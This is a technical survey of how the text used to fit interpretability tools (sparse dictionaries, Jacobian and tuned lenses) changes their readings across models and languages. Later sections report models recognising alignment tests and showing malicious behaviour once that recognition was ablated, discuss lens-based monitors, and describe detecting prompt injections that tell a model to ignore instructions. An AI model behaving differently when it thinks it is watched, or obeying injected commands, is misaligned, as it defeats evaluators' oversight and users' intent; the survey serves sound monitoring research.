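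Drift is compatible with strong dependence on the fitting text, because the text determines which directions get a feature, while chat training changes which of those features activate on a given token. On the same text, the base and chat models represent much the same concepts at similar frequencies, so the choice of text can matter more than the choice of model, as it did for refusal on Qwen. The Gemma-2-2B result is also consistent with this. Existing features in its web-fitted dictionary could steer the model, but the dictionary had no clean feature for refusal, and even 64 of its features rebuilt the refusal direction with a similarity of only 0.51.

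### Comparing corpora against a seed baseline

The LessWrong post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* roughly compares the effects of data and seed in the same setting. Its author fitted TopK dictionaries with 12,288 features to one layer of GPT-2 small. The corpora included three large general collections and TinyStories, a synthetic set of simple children's stories. Each pair of dictionaries from different corpora had the same seed.

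| Fitting text of the two dictionaries | Seed | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | same | 6.2% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | same | 11.5% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | same | 15.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | same | 23.6% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | same | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText for both | different | 54.9% |
| TinyStories for both | different | 55.7% |

Changing the corpus altered the dictionary far more than changing the seed, even when both corpora were broad, as with the Pile and RedPajama. When the sparsity or the type of SAE changed, 33 to 60 percent of features still matched. At this width, dictionaries trained on TinyStories were as stable across seeds as those trained on OpenWebText, which suggests that a narrow corpus does not by itself make a dictionary less reproducible. The post matches each feature to its nearest counterpart instead of pairing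 features one to one, so all its percentages may be slightly high. It also covers only one small model.

The comparison can be written as a single number. Let $M_{AB}$ be the average share of features matched between runs on corpora $A$ and $B$, and let $M_{AA}$ and $M_{BB}$ be the averages between separate runs on the same corpus. The effect of the corpus is then

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\,(M_{AA}+M_{BB}) - M_{AB}$$

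If $\Delta$ is near zero, a new corpus changes the dictionary no more than a new seed does. For OpenWebText and TinyStories, $\Delta$ is $55.3 - 15.5$, or about 40 percentage points.

The result depends on what varies between the runs on the same corpus. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that some stability studies change the starting weights and keep the data order, while others do the reverse. Lim and colleagues kept the order fixed and note that this probably makes their runs easier to match. A new corpus brings new documents in a new order, so a baseline that reuses the same documents in the same order will overstate $\Delta$. A fairer baseline gives each repeat run a new seed and a fresh sample from its corpus. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) varied the seed this way, changing both the starting weights and the text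 samples.

Shared starting weights can instead make dictionaries look alike. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had the same initial seed, and they suspect this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), two runs with different seeds and data orders had an average similarity of 0.93, and over 99.5 percent of features kept the same position in the list. Independent random starts would not produce matching positions, so both runs presumably began from the same dictionary. Fine-tuning one existing dictionary on each corpus may therefore reduce noise with little compute, provided the repeat runs also start from that dictionary.

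Comparisons for a monitor usually use a detection score or the similarity to a known direction. The dictionaries should be trained on the same model and layer, with the same width, sparsity and number of tokens, and with several runs on each corpus. With three runs on each of two corpora, the six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the corpus made no difference, the corpus predicted to do better would therefore take the top three places only one time in 20. With a single run per corpus, it would come out ahead half the time.

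## Jacobian lenses fitted in English and in Chinese

The fitting corpus affects which concepts get an entry in a sparse dictionary. A Jacobian lens gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction, whatever text it is fitted on. The choice of text can still change those directions, because the lens matrix $J_\ell$ is an average over the fitting corpus.

### Anthropic's recipe and its data tests

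In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers fit the lens on a default corpus of 1,000 pretraining-like sequences of 128 tokens. They compute derivatives backwards from the end of the network, one output coordinate at a time. This gives the effect of each activation on the sum of the final vectors at its own and all later positions. They average these effects over the positions in each sequence, then over the sequences. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they start from the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

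The whole corpus has 128,000 tokens, about 500 times fewer than Belrose and colleagues used for a tuned lens. But a 128-token sequence contains 8,256 pairs of positions in which the second is the same as or later than the first, and every pair contributes a full matrix of derivatives.

To measure lens quality, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets include two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhyming verse and multilingual prompts. A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept's token is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. The summary score is the area under the pass@k curve, with $k$ on a logarithmic scale, and equals 1 if the lens ranks every concept first at some layer.

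By this measure, a Jacobian lens fitted on only 10 sequences beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and using 1,000 brought modest further gains. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's J-Lens* describes an independent fit on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, in which the error shrank with the square root of the number of prompts and about 100 prompts were enough. But the post *J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2, a lens fitted on 30 sequences did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

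The Anthropic researchers also tried restricting the text distribution, excluding the first several tokens of each sequence, and excluding positions where the next token was not a letter or digit. None of these changes gave a meaningful improvement over the default.

This suggests that the default corpus is hard to beat for finding hidden intermediate steps. But a test of improvement can miss a change in the readings, because two lenses can recover the same number of concepts and still rank different words highest.

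### Same activations, different fitting language

To test for such a change directly, He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese web text from the C4 collection, usually with 100 texts per lens. They applied the lenses to the same activations, taken from the last token of 80 prompts at four layers each of Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Because the activations were identical, any difference between two readings had to come from the lenses. They call this dependence of the reading on the fitting text "corpus conditionality".

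Even two English lenses will differ a little if they are fitted on different samples of text. He and colleagues therefore fitted two lenses per language for Ministral, using separate sets of texts. The table shows the share of prompts on which two lenses rank different tokens first, at layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 for Ministral and layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 for Qwen.

| Model | Lenses compared | 1st layer | 2nd layer | 3rd layer | 4th layer |
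|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral | English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral | English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese, 100 texts | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese, 300 texts | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
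| Qwen | English and German, 100 texts | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and German, 300 texts | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |

For Ministral, lenses fitted in different languages disagree on 64 to 100 percent of prompts, while lenses fitted in the same language disagree on 1 to 10 percent.

Qwen has only one lens per language and corpus size, so there is no direct measure of how much lenses differ by chance. If the disagreement came mostly from small samples, tripling the corpus to 300 texts should have reduced it noticeably, but the rates hardly changed.

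The German comparison used 90 prompts and excluded cognates, words that look alike in both languages. English and German share an alphabet, so the effect does not require a change of script. It is much weaker at layer 29, where the model has less processing left in which the two languages could differ.

He and colleagues also fitted lenses on Qwen by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. These lenses are more similar to the tuned lens. The English and Chinese versions disagreed on 91, 94, 78 and 24 percent of prompts at the four layers. Some of this disagreement could be noise, since a regression on 100 texts estimates a very large matrix and there were no same-language refits for comparison. The type of lens also matters a good deal. The Jacobian and ridge lenses fitted on the same English corpus disagreed on 49 to 92 percent of prompts.

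The two lenses can have different top tokens in the same language, such as "big" and "large". To measure the apparent language, He and colleagues found the most frequent script among each lens's top tokens across the layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, this script was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. This split did not appear on control prompts whose expected token is the same in both languages, such as digits. The split was less frequent when the lenses were fitted on 300 texts, so the small corpus may have somewhat inflated the figure of 39.

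One of the prompts, in Chinese, translates as "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". For the same activation at layer 26 of Qwen, the lens fitted on English ranks "London" first, and the lens fitted on Chinese ranks 伦敦 ("London") first.

### Splitting a lens score into shared features

"London" and 伦敦 are different tokens with the same meaning, but in a count of disagreements they differ as much as "London" and "Tuesday". He et al. developed Sparse Readout Prism to find out what the two readings have in common.

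The method fits an SAE to the rows of the unembedding $W_U$ instead of to activations. The row $w_v$ for token $v$ becomes the average row $\bar w$, plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions $d_i$, plus a remainder $r_v$:

$$w_v = \bar w + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

Let $\tilde h = \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$ be the vector that the lens passes to the unembedding. The token's score is $\tilde h\cdot w_v$, so it splits in the same way:

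$$\tilde h\cdot w_v = \tilde h\cdot\bar w + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i) + \tilde h\cdot r_v$$

The term $z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i)$ is the contribution of feature $i$. It is large when the feature has a large coefficient in the token's row and the vector has a large component along the feature. The features belong to the unembedding, which is the same for every lens, so we can use the same list to compare an English lens with a Chinese one.

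For example, after a sentence about a programmer reproducing a crash, the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". This difference is the sum of the feature contributions (20.43) and a remainder (−0.06). The largest contributions come from features whose top tokens concern software defects, although the row for "bug" also uses features for insects.

The split is not always so accurate. He and colleagues count a score difference as covered if the features give the right sign and a size within half of the true one. Coverage was 81 percent on Qwen3.5-9B and 78 percent on Ministral, compared with 64 and 65 percent for the best simpler method on each model.

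For each lens, the researchers then found the dominant feature, the one with the largest contribution (positive or negative) to the top token's score. In the London example, both lenses have the same dominant feature. At that layer of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses have different top tokens on 51 percent of prompts but the same dominant feature on 75 percent.

The 75 percent includes prompts on which the lenses had the same top token. Across all four layers, when the top tokens differed, the lenses shared a dominant feature in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and 60 to 61 percent on Ministral. The overlap is weakest early in the network. At the first layer tested, the two Qwen lenses shared a dominant feature on only 26 percent of all prompts.

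The results are similar when all the features are considered together. He and colleagues treated the contributions to a lens's top token as one vector and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for two lenses.

| Readings compared | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Two Ministral lenses in the same language | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| English and Chinese lenses, both models | about 0.70 |
| English and Chinese lenses on Qwen, different top tokens only | 0.54 |
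| Different concepts from the same type of task | below 0.10 |

Some features might contribute to nearly every token and create overlap that has nothing to do with meaning, but the low value in the last row makes that unlikely. The English and Chinese lenses therefore read much of the same information from an activation, but the fitting language still changes how much each feature contributes.

Two details of the method make the exact percentages less certain. First, the SAE on the unembedding is independent of the text used to fit the lenses, but its training used English Wikipedia text. That text helped determine which tokens were sampled most often and which tokens' scores were kept accurate, so the SAE may represent English rows better than Chinese ones. Second, the features depend on the random seed, as they do in dictionaries fitted to activations. On Qwen3.5-2B, a newly trained dictionary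 recovered 72 to 75 percent of the tokens that two others had both associated with one side of a contrast, but the directions of matched features were often far apart. Another seed could therefore change how often two lenses share a dominant feature. On Ministral, a smaller dictionary gave similar overlap between the full lists of contributions.

### Known concepts and top tokens

In Anthropic's tests, the choice of fitting text hardly mattered, but He et al. found that it changed the top token on most prompts. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

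Suppose the English lens ranks "London" first and 伦敦 second, and the Chinese lens ranks them the other way round. Both lenses then have perfect pass@2 for "London", even though their top tokens always differ. Pass@k also counts a hit at any layer, while He and colleagues compare the lenses one layer at a time. A lens can therefore have the concept among its top $k$ tokens at some layer and still differ from another lens at most layers.

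Two Ministral lenses fitted on separate samples of 100 texts in the same language put the same token first on 90 to 99 percent of prompts. A small sample is evidently enough to estimate the average Jacobian for a given corpus, as the Anthropic researchers also found. English and Chinese have different averages, and adding more English text brings the lens closer to the English average.

It is less certain that a Chinese lens would do as well on Anthropic's test. If only the English word counted as a hit, "London" would drop from first to second place in the example above, lowering the score even though the reading was just as informative. The models also differ, and Sonnet 4.5 might represent the two languages more uniformly than an open model with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

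### English tokens as evidence of thinking in English

Researchers have used lenses to argue that multilingual models do much of their processing in English. In one of Anthropic's examples, Sonnet 4.5 answers a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small" with 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens shows the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers conclude that the model "thinks in English" in some sense and translates at the end.

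The experiments on Qwen and Ministral weaken the first step of this argument. If a lens fitted on Chinese would have shown 大 for the same activation, the English tokens reflect the fitting corpus as well as the model. A default lens is fitted on text that resembles pretraining data, which is likely to be mostly English, so it would tend to show concepts as English tokens whichever language the model was using, if it was using one at all.

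Anthropic's argument also rests on an intervention. Each token has a lens direction, its row of $W_U J_\ell$. The researchers put the directions of the original and the replacement token side by side in a matrix $V$, found the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, and swapped the two numbers:

$$h' = h + V\,(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The rest of the activation stays the same. Exchanging "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

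This is stronger evidence than a reading, because the model's output changed. It shows that the model uses something along those directions to choose a Chinese answer. But the directions get their English names from the lens, which was fitted on the default corpus. If the directions for "big" and 大 overlap, as the shared features on Qwen and Ministral suggest, a swap along the English directions also changes whatever the two words have in common. A follow-up experiment could fit a lens on Chinese text and swap its directions for 大 and 长. If that worked equally well, it would favour a representation shared between languages over a specifically English one.

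Other evidence that English has a special role comes from the logit lens, which involves no fitting. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied it to models such as Llama-3.1-70B as they generated text in French and other languages, and concluded that the models make decisions about meaning in English. The choice of fitting corpus cannot explain the English tokens in the logit lens, though its readings of intermediate layers are less reliable. English may well have a special role in many models, but the language of the tokens in a single fitted lens is poor evidence for it.

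### The average derivative as a least-squares slope

Two theoretical accounts help explain why the corpus has this influence. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect the Jacobian lens to ordinary linear regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer vector that follows from an activation $h$, at its own position and later ones. The straight-line rule that best predicts $f(h)$ from $h$ over a corpus, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

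$$W^{*} = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The lens uses the average derivative $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)]$ instead. Integration by parts turns this average into an expression that involves only the values of $f$ and the density $p$ of activations in the corpus:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^{\top}\big], \qquad s(h)=\nabla\log p(h)$$

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives

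$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = W^{*}$$

This is Stein's identity. For Gaussian activations, the average derivative is exactly the least-squares slope.

A model with a single coordinate shows how the corpus affects the lens. Let $f(h)=h^2$, whose derivative is $2h$. If activations are centred on 1 for English text and on −1 for Chinese text, the average derivative is 2 in English and −2 in Chinese. For Gaussian activations, the least-squares slopes are also 2 and −2. The function is the same in both languages, but the activations fall on different parts of the curve. The choice of text would make no difference only if $f$ were a straight line.

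When the activations are not Gaussian, the two slopes differ. Suppose $h$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average derivative of $h^2$ is still 2, but the least-squares slope is 4, because rare large values make the fitted line steeper. Yan and colleagues derive a general formula for this gap. They also point out a second source of error, since no straight line can follow a curve. On Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank towards the last layers, which may be why the lens works poorly early in the network.

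Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The Jacobian and ridge lenses differ on the same English text, which fits this objection, but this is not a clean test because the ridge penalty and the small sample also affect the regression. The identity is therefore best taken as a guide to what the lens approximates. The Anthropic researchers use it this way to motivate a variant of their lens that can identify multi-token words.

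Yan and colleagues also found that the average gives very unequal weight to different parts of the text. They measured the size of the derivative for each pair of positions, and a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. They built lenses from only the strongest pairs, using the same 200 WikiText examples each time. The next table shows the average number of layer and position combinations where a known concept was among the top ten tokens.

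| Position pairs used | All six tasks | Multilingual prompts | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 48.4 | 16.4 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 | 47.4 | 15.8 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 31.6 | 13.3 |

Selecting positions thus helped on average, but Anthropic's attempts to leave out positions did not. The rules for leaving out positions and the measures both differed. Pass@k gives full credit if a concept appears once at one layer, so the score can stay the same while the concept becomes visible in more places.

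### Context coherence

Ostrow and colleagues offer an explanation that does not need Gaussian activations. Take a direction $v$ of length 1 and nudge the activation along it in a context $c$, meaning a particular text and position. Let $K_{c,\tau}v$ be the resulting change in the final vector $\tau$ tokens later, and let $G_c v$ be the average of these changes over $\tau$. The strength of the lens's response to $v$ is then a product of three factors:

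$$\|J_\ell v\| = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}_{\text{magnitude}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}}_{\text{lag coherence}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c\,G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}}_{\text{context coherence}}$$

Magnitude is the average size of the effect. Lag coherence is high if the effect points the same way at all later tokens, as it might for the topic of a document. Context coherence is high if the effect points the same way in different texts. Both range from 0 to 1. An effect that points one way in half of the corpus and the opposite way in the other half has a context coherence of 0 and does not appear in the lens, however strong it is in each text.

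The researchers tested this on small artificial tasks in which they could set each factor separately. In one, a model had to track three hidden states, and a signal in the text sometimes reversed how it should read them. The predicted context coherence fell as reversals became more frequent, up to half the time. In two-layer transformers trained on the task, the lens ranked the three states in the predicted order, although the measured coherences were closer together than the theory implied.

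For real language models, they have so far shown only that averaging matters. They computed 768 derivative matrices for each of four models, on texts ranging from Wikipedia articles in six languages to recipes, contracts and code. The average matrix looked clearly different from the individual ones.

An invented example with two tokens shows how the theory applies to fitting languages. Suppose that a certain direction raises the score of "London" by 1 and that of 伦敦 by 0.2 in English contexts, and does the reverse in Chinese contexts. If a share $q$ of the fitting text is Chinese, the averages are

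$$\text{London}: \; 1-0.8q, \qquad \text{伦敦}: \; 0.2+0.8q$$

| Chinese share of the text | London | 伦敦 | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 | London |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | London |
| 49% | 0.61 | 0.59 | London |
| 51% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 伦敦 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 伦敦 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 伦敦 |

The scores change gradually as the share of Chinese text changes, but the top token switches between English and Chinese when the corpus is half of each. With a lens fitted on mostly English text, the English token would score much higher than the Chinese one. If 5 percent of the corpus were Chinese, for example, the scores would be 0.96 for the English token and 0.24 for the Chinese token.

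The two scores always add up to 1.2, so each can be split into a shared part, which is 0.6 at every mix, and a language part. In purely English or purely Chinese text, the language part is 0.4 for one token and −0.4 for the other. At an even mix, it is zero for both. The shared part therefore makes up 0.6 of the top token's score of 1 in both pure lenses. This resembles the London prompt on Qwen, where one feature dominated the scores of two different tokens. Computed from these two scores alone, the context coherence at an even mix is about 0.83, because the language parts cancel and the shared parts remain.

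### Varying how often the corpus discusses oversight

Language is a convenient property to vary because "London" and 伦敦 clearly mean the same thing. For safety work, it would be more worrying if a different corpus changed the apparent meaning of a reading. Anthropic's researchers found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in lens readings from models undergoing alignment evaluations, and took them as signs that the model recognised a test. When they removed the directions for these words from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour it had not shown before. If someone built a monitor on such readings, it would matter whether the words depended on the fitting corpus.

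He and colleagues propose an experiment on this question but have not run it. They would keep the language and task fixed, vary how often the fitting corpus discusses oversight, and apply the resulting lenses to identical activations. They would then compare how much each feature contributes to the difference in score between two possible actions. Separately, they would add or remove signs of oversight in the prompt to test whether those contributions track the action the model takes.

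Because a Jacobian lens averages over its fitting texts, the effect could be large for rare subjects. Suppose a direction raises "monitored" by 1 in texts about oversight and by 0 elsewhere, and raises "careful" by 0.1 in every text. Its average effect on "monitored" is larger only if more than a tenth of the corpus is about oversight, which would be over 100 of Anthropic's 1,000 sequences. With these invented numbers, a lens fitted on ordinary web text would rank "careful" higher, while one fitted on AI safety discussions could rank "monitored" higher. From the same activation, a reader could conclude that the model was being careful or that it thought someone was watching, depending on the lens.

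## Tuned lenses carried from one model or text type to another

A developer who updates a chat model, or starts using it as an agent, has to decide whether to keep the existing lens or fit a new one. For Jacobian lenses, changing the language of the fitting text can change the top token. For tuned lenses, researchers have studied changes in the model more than changes in the text.

### From LLaMA to Vicuna

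In 2023, Belrose and colleagues fitted one tuned lens to the base model LLaMA 13B and another to its chat version, Vicuna 13B. They fitted both on text from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. To apply the LLaMA lens to Vicuna, they kept the learned matrices and offsets but used Vicuna's unembedding. They then measured the KL divergence between the lens's prediction at each layer and Vicuna's final prediction.

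On RedPajama text, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's prediction than Vicuna's own lens was. On a set of conversations from Anthropic, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The transferred lens did much better than the logit lens.

A gap of 0.3 bits per byte is not trivial. If a token averages four bytes, it comes to 1.2 bits per token. The gap between two lenses is an average over the tokens $v$ that the model itself predicts:

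$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{transferred}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{own}})=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\log_2\frac{q_{\text{own}}(v)}{q_{\text{transferred}}(v)}\right]$$

In the worst case, a loss of 1.2 bits, Vicuna's own lens gives those tokens about 2.3 times as much probability as the transferred lens does, on a geometric average. The typical loss was smaller.

Both lenses were fitted on web text without chat, so the test on conversations shows only that LLaMA's lens works about as well on Vicuna's chats as Vicuna's own lens does. A lens fitted on chat might have worked better than either. One possible explanation for the larger gap on RedPajama is that Vicuna's own lens has an advantage mainly on the kind of text it was fitted on.

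Belrose and colleagues also moved lenses between layers of Pythia 12B, and this experiment suggests a cheap way to predict how well a lens will transfer. They compared the covariance matrices of the activations at two layers, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

Here $\langle A,B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of $\langle A,A\rangle_F$. The more similar the two matrices were, the less a lens's performance dropped when it was transferred, with a rank correlation of −0.78. A developer could compute the same similarity for web text and chat at a single layer, but whether it predicts the drop in performance there is untested.

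### A general lens on prompts that contain an attack

A second experiment in the 2023 paper does apply a lens to unfamiliar text. Belrose and colleagues used a tuned lens for Pythia 12B, presumably fitted on pretraining text as usual, to detect prompt injections, in which text inside a prompt is meant to override the user's instructions. They applied the lens to nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added command to ignore all instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

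A standard outlier detector, fitted only to normal prompts, used the probability that the lens gave to each answer option at each layer. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the detector had an AUROC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. The tuned lens did worst on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the attack only partly worked, lowering Pythia's accuracy from 95.5 to 62.6 percent. AUROC there was 0.64 with the tuned lens and 0.70 with the logit lens.

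So a lens fitted on general text can give useful readings on task prompts. But the normal prompts came from the same task as the test prompts, so the detector was never tested on unfamiliar kinds of harmless input. A simpler detector that used middle-layer activations without a lens did at least as well on nearly every task.

### Choosing a steering layer with a C4 lens

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used lenses to choose the layer at which to steer a model. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to make some output more likely, and it works much better at some layers than at others. Billa fitted tuned lenses to three small models on 100 million tokens of C4 web text, then applied them to short prompts such as "Paris is the capital of".

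For each lens, the recommended layer is the one where the lens most often ranks the correct answer first. The table compares these layers on Gemma-2-2B with the best layer found by exhaustive search. Each percentage is the steering effect at the recommended layer as a share of the effect at the best layer.

| Prompts | Best layer | Logit lens: layer | Logit lens: effect | Tuned lens: layer | Tuned lens: effect |
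|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The logit lens, which is not fitted, identified the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of the five kinds of prompt, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. Yet the tuned lens was often better at showing the answer. At layer 22, it ranked the right answer first on 70 percent of the geography prompts, compared with 26 percent for the logit lens.

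Billa argues that steering depends on how well a direction lines up with the model's own unembedding, which the logit lens measures directly. The tuned lens adds a correction that the steered model does not apply. On this account, the problem is what a tuned lens measures, so fitting it on different text would not solve it. The scores are also rough because some steering directions came from very few examples. For instance, only three analogy prompts had the target answer.

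In the same paper, Billa compared the C4 lens for Pythia-2.8B with the public lens from Pythia's developer, EleutherAI. That lens was probably fitted on the Pile, so this is close to a comparison of two corpora. Accuracy varied across layers in very similar ways under the two lenses, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. This is reassuring about switching between two broad English collections, but it is weaker evidence about individual readings. Accuracy is near zero in early layers and rises late under almost any lens, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

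### Lenses fitted on task prompts

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, fitted lenses on a small set of task prompts instead of general text. The 12 tasks included finding antonyms, capital cities and the first letter of a word. The tasks had 1,022 different inputs, each phrased eight ways, which gave about 8,176 activations per layer. Nadaf set aside a fifth of these to decide when to stop training.

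These lenses are much simpler than a standard tuned lens. Each coordinate of the activation gets its own scale and offset, with no mixing between coordinates:

$$T_\ell(h)=(1+\delta_\ell)\odot h+b_\ell,\qquad \min_{\delta_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|T_\ell(h_\ell)-h_{\text{final}}\|^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The target is the final activation, whereas a standard tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction. The next table shows how often the correct answer was among a lens's top ten tokens, averaged over all layers and tasks. The values are low because most layers show no answer.

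| Model | Logit lens | Fitted lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 3.9% | 3.8% |

Fitting made the lens slightly worse on the Llama and Mistral models and hardly changed it on Gemma. The drops are under one percentage point, but on Llama and Mistral they equal 9 to 18 percent of the original value. Nadaf suggests that squared error rewards the lens for reproducing whatever varies most in the final activation, such as syntax and position, at the expense of the answer.

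An invented example shows how this could happen, and how the fitting text comes into it. Suppose that one coordinate is the sum of two independent parts. The phrasing of the prompt contributes a variance of 9, and a fifth of this part survives to the final layer. The answer contributes a variance of 1 and survives in full. The best scale for the coordinate is then

$$1+\delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,\,h_{\text{final}})}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}=\frac{0.2\times 9+1\times 1}{9+1}=0.28$$

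The lens shrinks the answer to 28 percent of its proper size because the phrasing dominates the average. If every fitting prompt had the same phrasing, the lens would not shrink the answer.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, also fitted a lens on task data, but kept the usual affine map and KL objective. They studied whether different models rely on the same parts of a prompt. With the logit lens, open models agreed very little in the first half of their layers and noticeably more towards the end. As a check, they fitted tuned lenses on BoolQ training questions and applied them to 100 other BoolQ prompts, divided into 569 segments. The choice of lens did not seem to change their results significantly. They call the check exploratory because it used one seed and only some of the layers.

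### Corpus, sample size and the form of the map

The four studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say how much the fitting text mattered.

| Study | Fitting text | Amount | Form of the lens | Compared with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Mostly pretraining text | About 65 million tokens | Full matrix, KL objective | Closer to the model's final prediction |
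| Billa | C4 | 100 million tokens | Affine map | Answers visible earlier, worse choice of steering layer |
| Nadaf | Prompts for 12 tasks | About 8,176 activations per layer | Scale and offset, squared error | Slightly worse on four of six models |
| Chlenski and colleagues | BoolQ questions | A subset of the training set | Affine map, KL objective | No clear difference in agreement between models |

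Nadaf fitted on task prompts, but also used a simpler map, a different objective and about 8,000 times fewer activations than Belrose and colleagues, so we can't conclude from the third row that task prompts make poor fitting text.

The form of a lens affects how much data is needed to fit it. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, a full matrix has 16.8 million entries, while Nadaf's lens has 8,192 adjustable numbers. Fitting the full matrix by least squares on about 6,500 activations would require estimating 4,097 numbers for each output coordinate. Even if the activations were independent and Gaussian, the error on new examples would be about 2.7 times the minimum for a linear map. Eight phrasings of the same input are far from independent, so the actual error would probably be higher.

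Nadaf's lens only scales and offsets each coordinate, so more data of the same kind would not have taught it to move information between coordinates. If a layer stores the answer in its first coordinate and the unembedding reads it from the second, the lens cannot recover it. Nadaf's follow-up suggests that the form of the lens and its training target matter a lot. On the first-letter task, neither the logit lens nor the fitted lens had the right answer in its top ten more than 8.1 percent of the time at any layer of the Gemma chat model. A small nonlinear probe trained on fewer than 700 activations reached 91 percent on words it had not seen, while the same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels reached only 35 percent. The probe had the advantage of labelled answers, but its result shows that the information was present in activations from the same prompts.

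The BoolQ check supports the same conclusion, since a lens with the usual form and objective did no visible harm even when fitted on narrow text. However, the check measured agreement between models, not how often a lens shows the right answer. Fitting Nadaf's simple lens on web text, and a full lens on a much larger set of task prompts, would separate the effects of the fitting text from those of the lens's form and objective.

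### One lens across several stages of post-training

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition problems. The first was trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also on automatically checked results. Dalton used Jacobian lens readings to find where processing differed between versions, but concluded that the readings did not show what those differences do.

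When the same lens is used for every version of a model, differences between readings cannot come from changes in the lens. The lens may still fit some versions better than others, so its accuracy needs to be checked on each. Fitting a new lens to each version avoids that problem, but a change in the reading may then come from the lens. The unembedding can also change between versions, so identical activations can give different readings.

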